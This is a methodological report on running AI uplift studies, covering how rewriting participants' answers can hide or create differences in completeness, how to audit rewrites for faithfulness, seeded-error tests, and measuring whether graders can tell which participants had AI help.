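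The same corrections would have moved the second measure, the ratio of the AI arm's mean score to the control arm's, away from its alert level. The ratio was 1.97 and the AI arm's mean score was 0.668, so the control arm's was about 0.339. If the rewriter restored 22 percent of the missing points in both arms, the scores would rise to about 0.74 and 0.48, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The participants' protocols would be unchanged, but the model would look more dangerous by the count of failures and less helpful by the ratio.

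The ratio was so close to its alert level of 2 that a small difference in how rewriting affected the two arms could have raised it past that level. For example, this would have happened if the rewriter had removed just over 1.5 percent of the points the control arm had earned and left the AI arm's score unchanged.

Anthropic describes these thresholds as highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. By that standard, reducing the average from 5.8 failures to 4.5 makes little practical difference. Correcting one failure matters much more when a protocol has only one, because graders would then see none. A rewriter that silently corrected 10 percent of critical failures would remove the only failure from one in ten such protocols. If it corrected each failure independently, it would remove both failures from only one in a hundred protocols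 with two.

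## How rewriting can hide or create differences in completeness

A rewriter who gets every fact right can still change a score by leaving out or adding details. The risk is greatest in studies that score completeness, as OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 did.

### Whether GPT-4 made answers more complete or only longer

OpenAI scored completeness from 1 to 10. A 10 meant that an answer gave every detail needed to carry out the key steps, including the tacit knowledge that instructions often omit. With access to GPT-4, experts averaged 0.82 points higher and students 0.41 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

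OpenAI was unsure what the gain meant. Language models write at length and so tend to include relevant details, whereas people searching the internet don't always record every detail they find, even when they consider it important. The AI arm's answers may have been more complete in substance, or its participants may only have written more down.

The extra detail could be a by-product of how AI models write. Suppose a control participant reads that a solution has to cool before use but leaves this out as too obvious, while another participant's answer mentions it because GPT-4 includes such details by default. The two would do equally well in the lab, but the one with GPT-4 would score higher. The trial's timing fits this explanation, since participants had five hours but the median participant finished in a little over three, so most of the control arm could have written more.

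But a fuller written plan may be the help that matters. People forget steps they haven't written down, and a colleague who follows the plan has only the written version to work from. The spare time fits this explanation equally well, because control participants who don't know that a detail is missing have no reason to keep writing.

The disagreement is over whether the person who carries out the plan could fill its gaps. Researchers can test this for the participants who wrote the plans. After participants submit their answers and close their browsers and chatbots, researchers ask both arms the same short questions, such as whether the solution needs to cool. Control participants who answer correctly knew more than they wrote. But the questions contain hints, so the test would probably overstate what participants would remember unprompted.

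Rewriting can't resolve the question, because a rewriter sees only what participants wrote. A researcher who cuts every answer to the same length, suspecting that AI answers are merely long, removes needed details along with unnecessary text.

### How a common length limit hides uplift

In this invented example, participants explain how to calibrate a pH meter, which measures acidity, using buffers (solutions of known acidity). The rubric awards one point for each of ten details. A rewriter limits every answer to 80 words, which shortens only the AI-assisted answer because the control answer is already under the limit.

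| Rubric detail | AI answer | AI answer, shortened | Control answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the buffers reach room temperature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start with the pH 7 buffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use a second buffer near the sample's pH | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait for a steady reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rinse the electrode between buffers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blot the electrode instead of rubbing it | Yes | No | No |
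| If the reading drifts, clean the electrode and start again | Yes | No | No |
| Keep the electrode in storage solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use fresh buffer each time | No | No | No |
| Record the date and result | No | No | No |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The uplift falls from three details to one, although the shortened answer contains no false statement. Graders can't notice the loss. The same problem arises with AI assistants that remember a user's preference for short answers. According to *Remembered as Brief* (2026), users can't tell a dropped item from one that was never relevant.

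A target length is worse than a limit because the rewriter has to add to short answers. To bring a 50-word control answer up to 80 words, the rewriter might add a standard detail such as blotting the electrode. The control answer would then score 6, and the measured uplift would be zero.

If the rewriter adds nothing, the result depends on the share of details, *k*, that each arm's answers keep:

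measured uplift = (*k* in AI arm × details in AI answer) − (*k* in control arm × details in control answer)

If the rewriter keeps 75 percent of the 8 details in the AI answer and all 5 in the control answer, the measured difference is 0.75 × 8 − 1 × 5 = 1 detail. If the rewriter kept less than 62.5 percent of the AI answer's details, AI help would appear to make answers less complete. In OpenAI's trial, the experts' gain was 0.82. On a scale with one point per detail, losing one more detail per answer in the AI arm than in the control arm would have more than canceled that gain.

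### What models leave out and what they add

The most relevant measurements come from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, in which 23 models reduced scientific abstracts to bullet points and then expanded those to at most 250 words. Depending on the model, the rewrites kept an average of 75 to 90 percent of an abstract's numbers. These averages count abstracts without numbers, about a third of the total, as fully preserved. Without them, the range is roughly 63 to 86 percent. The true loss is somewhat smaller, because a reformatted number, such as 0.37 written as 37%, counted as missing.

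The rewrites were longer than the originals in 63.7 percent of cases, but a long rewrite isn't necessarily a complete one. Two people who compared 80 rewrites with their originals found that the rewrites had lost specific details and added textbook background and claims of significance. One rewrite described a titration procedure that the original didn't mention, and an addition like that could earn a point in a graded answer. Models also lengthened people's comments in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), while comments edited with expert guidance stayed closer to their original length.

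Models that shorten a text tend to keep the main points and drop the qualifications. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models condense companies' quarterly reports into a fixed number of bullet points. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25 percent of the facts in the reports but only 9 percent in the summaries. Asking the models for this context reduced the share of summaries that changed an AI reader's investment judgment, but only from 31.5 to 21.2 percent. The summaries were about 4 percent as long as the reports, so a lightly trimmed one-page answer should lose much less.

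Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found a similar pattern in 4,900 summaries. Most of the ten models generalized more broadly than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a laboratory procedure, the details most likely to be lost are conditions and fallback steps, such as what to do if the reading drifts. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that exact values are also among the first details summaries lose.

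If a form has separate fields, a model may also move a warning away from the step it belongs to. In *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing*, Kim (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a sentence of at most 25 words on a simulation result, plus a note for the research group's files. All 30 sentences included a numerical qualification, such as how far the result was from the experimental value. When the instructions assigned the detailed comparison to the note, none of the sentences included one, although 29 of the 30 notes did. A reminder to be accurate and complete made no difference, but a rule to keep any important qualification with the value it affects restored it in 25 of 30 sentences. Paragraphs of up to 120 words always kept some qualification, so the short format may have contributed to the omissions.

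Merging repeated instructions can remove information that seems redundant but isn't. If a participant writes "rinse the electrode" after each of three buffers, a version that says it only once no longer shows when to rinse. Another participant might write "keep the tip wet" at the start and again in capitals at the end. The repetition suggests they know which mistake would ruin the electrode, and a rubric may give credit for that.

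Smoothing can make an answer look more complete than it was. For example, a rewrite might change "Give it a bit to settle, maybe" to "Allow the reading to stabilize", which earns the point for waiting for a steady reading. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase one-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across this task and a second one, rewriting the findings as news, four of the five models made the most tentative findings sound more certain at least half the time.

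Belem and colleagues instructed models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty when paraphrasing, but this lowered the average rate at which certainty changed only from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. The rate rose when the models always chose the most likely next word, a setting that researchers might prefer because it makes rewrites easier to reproduce. A language model judged the differences in certainty, but its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did.

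### Which arm loses more detail

A length limit mostly removes detail from the AI arm, whose answers tend to be longer. Formatting rules can also remove detail before any rewriting, if participants pass them on to the chatbot. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) told three small models to answer questions without bullet points, numbered lists or dashes. The answers were 89 percent as long as unrestricted ones but contained only 58 percent of their claims.

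Larger models had the same problem. Across all the style bans tested, comprehensiveness ratings fell by 34.7 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 25.9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the bans on commas and on the word "the", the three small models also answered freely and then rewrote their answers to comply. The rewrites kept over 90 percent of the original length for two models and 59 percent for the third, far more than when the ban came with the question. Removing bullet points after participants submit is therefore safer than forbidding them in the instructions.

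Rewriting tends to lose more detail from informal prose, which would affect the control arm more. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), open models rewrote patients' accounts of their illness as standard clinical descriptions. According to an AI judge, the rewrites kept 96 percent of the facts from accounts in a clinical style, but only 84 and 81 percent from accounts in two more personal styles.

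In the pH example, if rewriting kept 96 percent of the details in the AI answer and 81 percent of those in the control answer, the uplift would rise from 3 details to about 3.6. If both answers had contained five details, the same rates would create an uplift of 0.75 details where none existed.

Style alone may not explain the gap, because the personal accounts were more than twice as long and the models were told to leave out remarks about money, family pressure and emotion. The models also added a numerical age that the original didn't give in 34 percent of the rewrites of personal accounts, with a median error of eight years. Rewriting could therefore add details to a control answer as well as remove them.

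### Remedies and their costs

Setting no length target is the simplest remedy, but graders can then use length to guess who had AI help. This may matter less with a precise rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models answer and grade 24 exam questions. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7), but a comparison across writers showed no bonus for length itself. Human experts may react to length differently.

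A compromise is to give each answer its own word range based on its original length, as the paraphrasing prompt in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) does. Researchers should remove greetings and stock phrases before calculating the range, or the rewriter will need to replace them with other text to stay within it.

Putting one claim on each line, as in extraction, makes details easy to find, but some claims, such as "do the same with the other one", don't make sense alone. *ReqGenX* (2026) describes a process that split software requirements documents into single statements and fitted these into templates. Claude preserved 52.7 to 84.2 percent of the content, depending on the documents, while GPT-4o preserved as little as 23.5 percent. Implicit and loosely structured statements seemed especially hard to convert, so untidy answers would probably lose the most content.

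Singh and colleagues also found that a fixed form kept 72 to 80 percent of the facts, compared with 81 to 96 percent for a prose rewrite, though their form had no field for some of the facts. A rewriter can limit the loss by keeping each condition on the same line as its step and keeping claims that depend on each other together.

Writing "not stated" in an empty field gives the rewriter an alternative to inventing a detail, and graders don't have to wonder whether the detail is elsewhere in the text. But it can also lead to a harsher grade, because "Storage: not stated" draws attention to an omission that graders might overlook in prose. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models also overlook gaps, and cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025) in which marking the gaps with placeholders recovered much of the models' lost performance.

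A harsher grade may be more accurate. Suppose graders reading prose miss one gap in five and award the point anyway. The AI answer in the pH example, which has two gaps, would average 8.4, and the control answer, which has five, would average 6, so the measured uplift would be 2.4. Making the gaps visible would restore the true uplift of 3. But five "not stated" entries could make the control participant look careless, and if a grader then refused credit for one vague step, the uplift would rise to 4.

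The label can also imply a fault where there is none. For example, someone who measures acidity with paper strips doesn't need to say how to store an electrode. Researchers should therefore use the label only for fields that every sensible answer needs, and tell graders to deduct only the point assigned to a missing field.

Another remedy is to score content and usability separately. Graders can score content by marking each rubric detail as present, vague or absent, much as the AI judges did in *Remembered as Brief*. They can score usability by judging how easily a trained stranger could follow the document. A long AI answer might then score 8 for content but poorly for usability because the reader has to search for the steps. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends scoring readability separately from faithfulness of content, and reporting length.

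Graders may still fail to judge qualities separately when each has its own scale. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had ten evaluators with technical training compare restricted and unrestricted answers without knowing which was which. Under the restrictions, ratings of information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of surface qualities such as readability, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. But for one model, ratings of comprehensiveness and helpfulness fell by almost the same amount, 27.0 and 27.4 percent, so the evaluators may not have judged the two separately. Using different graders for content and usability reduces this risk but adds a second round of grading, which would take 55 hours for 110 answers at half an hour each.

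## Auditing whether a rewrite is faithful

A rewriter that did well on pilot answers can still change the content of an answer in the actual study, so researchers need to compare every rewritten version with its original before grading starts. A program can check with little effort whether numbers, names and similar details match. A claim-by-claim comparison then finds changes of meaning that leave those details intact. Experts also read a random sample to look for errors that the first two checks missed.

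### Matching details automatically

The program lists these details in both versions and flags any difference:

- every number with its unit, and what it refers to
- names of substances, organisms and equipment
- negations and limits, such as "not", "without", "only" and "at least"
- the order of the steps

The program has to record what each number refers to, because a rewriter could swap the temperatures of two tubes and both versions would still contain 20 °C and 40 °C. It should also count how many times each quantity appears, or it will miss cases where "5 g" appears in two steps and the rewriter drops it from one.

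Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, built a similar checker to test "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detection software classifies it as human-written. The checker covers numbers, dates, quotations, and the names of people and organizations. In two rounds of validation, 84 to 100 percent of the changes it flagged were real, and it found 93 to 95 percent of the changes it was meant to find. AI systems did the validation, with no human check.

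One humanizer kept at least 97 percent of the numbers and names in text from American federal agencies but reworded 67 to 78 percent of the quotations, despite an instruction in its prompt to leave them unchanged.

The checker matches numbers by value, so it treats $1.9 billion and 1,900 million as the same. That is too lenient for a laboratory answer, where even an accurate conversion can affect the score. The checker also misses dropped hedges such as "nearly". It doesn't check building names, so it would not flag "Champlain Towers South" misspelled as "Champlian Towers South". Giving the checker a list of the task's reagents and equipment would prevent similar gaps in an uplift study.

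Flagged answers should go to a person for review, not fail automatically, because a rewrite can add or remove a negation without changing the meaning. For example, "Don't leave the tube uncovered" means the same thing as "keep the tube covered."

Exact matching misses many changes a reader would notice. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles while preserving every fact. Dollar amounts differed in only 0.3 percent of the rewrites and years in 1.0 percent. But when two other language models compared the rewrites with the originals, one flagged 3.3 percent and the other 11.7 percent for a change that could affect the outcome of the complaint. Some of these changes concerned how certain the writer was or who was responsible, which comparing dollar amounts and years can't detect.

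### Why a similarity score is not enough

It is tempting to replace all this with a single score for how similar the two versions are. The usual score compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers mentioned earlier. For embeddings *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original answer and the rewrite is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Changing a single number, such as 8 g to 0.8 g, barely lowers it.

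*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two edits to a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. A threshold high enough to reject the negation would also reject the harmless edit.

A rewrite can also score high on similarity and still omit a lot of detail. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reports that rewritten abstracts had an average similarity to their originals of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.11 for pairs of unrelated abstracts. Yet the rewrites kept on average only 70 to 87 percent of the originals' capitalized names and terms, and lost many of the numbers.

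Counting shared words is no better. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo et al., 2026) describes earlier tests in which a common measure of word overlap sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

Similarity scores can still reveal major failures. *PeerReveal* (2026) compared the claims in AI-rewritten peer reviews with those in the human originals. On a scale where identical claims score 100, the rewrites of machine-learning reviews scored 78.4, while new AI reviews of the same papers scored 62.9. An unusually low score could therefore show that a rewriter had summarized an answer or written a new one, but a high score doesn't show that the rewriter kept the details.

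### Comparing claims in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment check applies this test to individual claims:

1. Split both versions into single claims, keeping each condition with its step.
2. For each claim in the rewritten version, ask whether the original implies it. If not, the rewriter has added or altered something.
3. For each claim in the original, ask whether the rewritten version implies it. If not, the rewriter has lost or altered something.

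In this invented example, a participant writes, "Put one tube in water at 20 °C and one at 40 °C. Don't seal them. Measure the gas after a while." The rewrite is "Place one tube in water at 20 °C and another at 40 °C. Measure the gas after 30 minutes."

| Claim | Does the other version imply it? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one tube at 20 °C, one at 40 °C | Yes | Preserved |
| Original: don't seal the tubes | No | Lost |
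| Original: measure the gas after a while | Yes, because 30 minutes is a while | No change found |
| Rewritten: measure the gas after 30 minutes | No | Added |

An auditor has to look for each of the original's claims in the rewrite to catch the lost warning about sealing the tubes, and for each of the rewrite's claims in the original to catch the added time, which earns a rubric point.

Whoever runs the check must judge from the text alone, because someone who knows the buffer recipe could read "8 g" as an obvious slip for "0.8 g" and decide that the rewriter had changed nothing.

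Some language models are trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used one to compare altered summaries with their originals, sentence by sentence, and counted contradictions. An uplift study should also flag sentences labeled "neither", because a rewrite can add a detail such as "30 minutes" without contradicting the original answer. The paper notes that its check can't distinguish negations that preserve the overall meaning from those that change it, so a person still has to read the flagged sentences.

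Researchers should look at each failed claim instead of the average score. If 19 claims score 0.98 and one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.93.

Gharsallah and colleagues took correct answers to general questions and added errors in four increasing amounts. Checking each claim in an answer separately tracked the amount of error better than asking a language model for an overall judgment. However, ranking answers by how wrong they are is a different task from finding one altered value in an otherwise faithful page.

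### How well language models find small changes

Language models comparing two texts reliably find large changes but are much less reliable at finding small ones. Priest first tested his two auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, on complaints with deliberately altered facts, such as an added bank error that cost the customer money. They flagged 99 and 98 percent of the altered complaints, respectively.

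On the ordinary rewrites, the same auditors agreed little more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.16). At least one auditor flagged 13.2 percent of the rewrites, but both flagged only 1.8 percent. This suggests that a model can pass a test on obvious changes and still be unreliable at finding subtle ones. Priest did not compare the auditors' judgments with a human's, so it isn't clear which auditor was more accurate.

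Omissions are especially hard for models to find. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed models an original document and a copy with lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. Three models that scored at least 86 out of 100 at finding inserted lines scored an average of 57 percent lower on missing ones. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for audits because a typical faulty rewrite may have lost only one detail. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

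*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) found that language models still had trouble detecting omissions. It tested eight ways of using a language model to check medical notes against consultation transcripts. The models scored a flawed note below the correct version 79 to 94 percent of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omission, where 50 percent is chance.

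It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Two versions of this method caught 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 3 and 6 percent of the correct notes. An answer and its rewrite should be easier to compare than a transcript and a note, because they are short and should match almost line by line. The paper also mentions a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, which is a good reason to have people review some of the rewrites.

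Altered meaning can be hard to detect even when a model checks one sentence at a time. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), GPT-5 was good at finding parts of a conversation that a summary had left out, but both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled to detect changed meaning. Missing such changes matters because the stronger models that Laban and colleagues tested mostly altered content instead of deleting it.

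A single model's verdict can therefore make a rewriter look better than it is. *PeerReveal* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare 1,810 rewritten reviews with their sources, and the model labeled 91.2 percent of them faithful. Most of the failures it found were dropped details, such as a citation. If it missed omissions as often as the models in the medical study did, the true share was lower.

A sensible approach is to use two models from different families as auditors, neither of them the rewriter, and have a person check every answer that either one flags. When Priest had complaints rewritten into a standard style, which is close to what an uplift study would do, 6.5 percent of them were flagged by at least one auditor. At that rate, a person would check about seven answers out of 110.

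### Expert review of a random sample

The reviewers should be subject experts who take no part in rewriting or grading. People who check their own rewrites will tend to repeat their misreadings, and graders who read the originals would see the cues that rewriting was meant to remove. Nobody should tell the reviewers which arm an answer comes from. They may still guess from the original's prose, so they should report specific differences rather than an overall verdict.

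For doubtful cases, the guidelines in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tell reviewers to ask whether any possible evidence would support one version of a claim but not the other. Reviewers in an uplift study can instead ask whether any rubric item could get a different score. The rubric test is stricter about hedges, because a rubric may give less credit for a step that the participant was unsure about, while the guidelines treat a change from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as a difference in tone.

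Two reviewers should read each answer independently. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, two people checked the rewrites and noted 11 recurring kinds of change to the content, but only three kinds appeared in both people's notes. They wrote their notes without a checklist, and one based on the rubric should help reviewers notice the same things.

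The sample should be random, include equal numbers from each arm, and include answers that passed the first two checks. Reviewing only flagged answers would exaggerate how often the rewriter changes something and couldn't reveal what the checks miss.

Reviewers who see one good rewrite after another may stop looking carefully. In *Brittlebench* (2026), about 98 percent of people's ratings of a model's paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5, so the researchers mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to keep the low end of the scale meaningful. Planting bad rewrites in an uplift study also measures how many unfaithful changes the reviewers miss. If they catch eight of ten planted changes and find changes in 4 percent of the real rewrites, the true rate is probably closer to 5 percent.

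### The seeded-error test

A seeded error is a known mistake planted in a test answer to see whether the rewriter preserves it. The test measures silent correction directly, and researchers can run it before the study begins:

1. Collect pilot answers from people with AI access and people without it.
2. Have a specialist plant one or two errors in each answer, each affecting a rubric item, and record them in a key.
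3. Have the rewriter process the answers under the same instructions as in the real study. Human editors should receive them mixed in with ordinary answers.
4. Use the key to classify each error as preserved, corrected, deleted or replaced by a different mistake.

Suppose the specialist plants 50 errors and the rewriter corrects seven of them. The silent-correction rate is 7 ÷ 50, or 14 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 26 percent, using the Wilson method because it works well for proportions from small samples. If the rewriter corrected errors equally often in both arms and introduced none, then by the earlier formula these corrections would shrink the measured uplift by the same 7 to 26 percent.

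The rate must be a share of all the planted errors. Lee and colleagues report 58.6 percent for olmOCR-2-7B, but that is a share of the scrambled words it transcribed wrongly, so it restored a smaller share of all the scrambled words.

The result also depends on which errors the specialist plants. Lee and colleagues found that models restored scrambled words of four to six letters up to 10 percent of the time, but didn't restore long words at all. The specialist should therefore copy the kinds of mistakes that pilot participants made, including missing units, reversed steps, contradictions and omissions. It is better not to have a language model invent them. Gharsallah and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that used errors written by people because those written by models were systematically different.

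Researchers should run the test separately on prose typical of each arm, because the formula uses a separate rate for each arm. Planting the same errors in both kinds of prose shows whether style alone affects the rate. But to estimate the rates in the real study, researchers need to plant errors typical of each arm.

Fifty errors per arm are too few to compare the arms well. If the rewriter corrected seven of 50 in one arm and three of 50 in the other, the difference would be 8 percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to 21. Researchers need about 75 independent errors per arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true correction rates of 5 and 20 percent, and about 140 for rates of 5 and 15 percent.

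The test answers also contain correct items, and the share of these that the rewriter makes wrong is the rate of introduced errors. Running the rewritten test answers through the rest of the audit shows how many of the rewriter's changes the audit would catch. If it catches six of the seven corrections, the graders would see a corrected version of only one of the 50 planted errors, or 2 percent.

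### How many items to check

Finding no changes in a sample doesn't mean the rewriter never makes any. If the true rate of change is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound on the rate with 95 percent confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent items checked, none changed | Upper bound on the rate of change |
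|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If reviewers find even one change, they need 473 items instead of 299 to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

Items from the same answer are not independent. If a rewriter misreads which tube is the control, several items can change at once, and a model that starts summarizing may shorten every step that follows. Thirty answers with ten items each give 300 items, but the upper bound could be anywhere from 1.0 percent, if the items are independent, to 9.5 percent, if all the items in an answer always change together.

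The usual adjustment divides the number of items by a factor that depends on *m*, the number of items per answer, and *r*, the correlation between items in the same answer:

effective number of items = total items ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 items are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the bound is 2.8 percent. But when reviewers find no changes, the correlation can't be estimated from the data, so the safe choice is to count answers instead of items.

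The number of items per source can make a large difference to the width of the interval. Priest's main audit covered 1,440 rewrites, but they came from only 40 complaints. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3 percent of the rewrites, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.6 percent. If the 1,440 rewrites had been independent, the interval would have been about 2.5 to 4.4 percent. Wang and colleagues' 92 passages came from 68 articles, and accounting for passages that shared an article barely changed their intervals.

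In a study with 110 answers, experts could review them all. At 20 minutes each, that would take one reviewer about 37 hours. This would eliminate sampling uncertainty about those answers, though the reviewer could still miss changes.

### Asking participants to approve the rewrite

Participants know what they meant, so they can catch misreadings that no outside reviewer would notice. A participant who wrote "make up to 100 ml" can see that the rewrite "use no more than 100 ml" is wrong.

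*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) gives some evidence that such checks work. An AI system read the handwritten answers in 61 exams, and its mistakes would have lowered the grades on three of them. The students caught the mistakes in all three when they reviewed the results. But students have little reason to report a misreading that raises their grade, and participants in an uplift study may likewise approve a rewrite without mentioning that it corrected an error.

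Asking participants to approve the rewrite also gives them a second chance at the task. Someone who sees "8 g in 100 ml" neatly typed may realize the mistake and say they meant 0.8 g. Participants who have looked up the procedure since the session could improve their answers even more, and those in the AI arm could ask the chatbot. In a misuse study, researchers would also show participants a cleaner version of a dangerous plan, possibly with its errors corrected.

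Researchers who want participants' approval can limit these problems by asking for it at the end of the session, after everyone has closed their browsers and chatbots. Participants see both versions side by side and can mark only passages where the rewrite differs from what they wrote, without adding or changing anything. If a complaint is valid, the coordinator restores the original words. Participants in both arms should follow the same procedure, and the rest of the audit should go ahead even if they approve every rewrite.

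### What to do when a rewrite fails

Before anyone sees the real answers, researchers should decide what counts as a failure and what will happen next. One workable set of rules is:

1. Repair: if the rewriter changed one or two details, the coordinator puts back the participant's own words, including any mistakes, and repeats the checks.
2. Rewrite again: if the rewriter changed more than that, or the repair fails, it gets one new attempt, starting from the original.
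3. Grade the original: if the second attempt also fails, graders receive the participant's own text with only its formatting cleaned by the script.

Repairing an answer may leave a few words in the participant's style, but restoring the content is usually more important. The limit of one new attempt matters because if a model keeps rewriting until a version passes, that version may simply have changes that the checks can't detect.

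Grading an original answer preserves its content but also lets graders see its style. Control answers tend to need heavier editing, so more of their rewrites may fail. If graders receive six originals from the control arm and one from the AI arm, they could use untidy prose to guess the arm. The rules should therefore limit how many answers can reach the third step, for example to 5 percent of either arm. If either arm exceeds the limit, the researchers change the rewriter or its instructions and redo every answer in both arms. Dropping the failed answers could bias the result, just as dropping refused ones would.

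The same rules must apply whether a change helps or hurts a participant, because correcting a quantity alters the score just as losing a step does. The person who applies the rules should see only the random codes, not the arms or scores. Otherwise, someone who expects the AI to help could dismiss a lost detail as trivial in one arm and restore it in the other.

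## Testing whether graders can still tell who had AI help

An audit shows whether rewriting preserved the content of participants' answers, but even a faithful rewrite can reveal who had AI help. Researchers can test for this by collecting arm guesses, in which graders guess whether each participant had AI help.

### Collecting arm guesses

Graders should guess only after they have scored every answer and can no longer change a score. If they had to guess after each answer, they would start looking for signs of AI in the next one. For each answer, the form should ask:

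- Did this participant have AI access? (yes, no or don't know)
- If you answered "don't know", which would you pick if you had to?
- How confident are you, from 1 to 5?
- What in the answer led you to this guess?

The first question for graders has to be whether the participant had AI help. If a language model has rewritten every answer, graders would be right to answer yes to "Does this read like AI?" for both arms.

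In their study of AI-written articles, Russell and colleagues collected similar information: a label, a confidence rating, highlighted passages and a written explanation. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Readers who seldom wrote with language models did barely better than chance, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39.

A "don't know" answer can also mislead. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that it may come from people who have a hunch but want to appear balanced. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) argues that telling people to choose "don't know" unless they are quite sure can increase how many people choose it.

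The follow-up question helps show whether undecided graders are being cautious or can't tell who had AI help. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives the counts from a 1994 cholesterol trial that asked undecided participants to guess anyway. Of the 246 who did, 124 were right, almost exactly half, so as a group they didn't know. Graders who have read dozens of chatbot answers might guess better.

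### Bang's blinding index

The usual summary of such guesses is Bang's blinding index, which researchers calculate separately for each arm:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses, including "don't know"

If graders guess correctly for 24 of an arm's 40 answers, guess wrongly for 8, and say "don't know" for the other 8, the index is (24 − 8) ÷ 40 = 0.4.

*Assessment of blinding in clinical trials* (Bang, Ni and Davis, 2004) proposed the index for medical research. A value of 1 means a complete lack of blinding, and 0 is consistent with perfect blinding. A value of −1 means everyone guessed wrong, which may also be a sign of unblinding, since people could be telling the arms apart but mixing up which is which.

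Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as a sign of good blinding, and some accept up to 0.3. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these cutoffs ad hoc and put more weight on the estimate and its confidence interval. For the 40 answers above, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.65, and it would be wider if the same few graders made all the guesses.

One arm's index is hard to interpret without the other's. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyzed, nearly all the patients guessed that they had received real acupuncture. The index was therefore 1 for the 42 who had, since all of them guessed correctly, and −0.81 for the 21 who had received a sham treatment, since 19 of them guessed wrong.

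The same pattern is likely after a language model has rewritten every answer. If graders suspect AI help in most answers, the index might be 0.4 in the AI arm and −0.4 in the control arm. This distorts the measured uplift little, because graders suspect both arms equally.

The two indexes can be combined to estimate how much harm recognition could do. As before, let *t* be the share of the AI arm's answers that graders believe had AI help, and *f* the share of the control arm's. If nobody answers "don't know", the AI arm's index is 2*t* − 1 and the control arm's is 1 − 2*f*, so:

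*t* − *f* = (AI arm's index + control arm's index) ÷ 2

If both arms have the counts from the first example, *t* is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6, *f* is 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2, and the difference is 0.4. If graders took half a point off every answer they suspected, the study would understate the uplift by 0.2 points, which is most of the 0.25-point gain in accuracy that OpenAI measured for students.

Two medical trials have used the index to test whether experts could recognize AI work. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists reviewed assessments of heart function without knowing whether an AI system or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans, had made them. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues obtained the counts of their guesses:

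| Source of assessment | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 0.07 |
| Sonographer | 573 | 418 | 764 | 0.09 |

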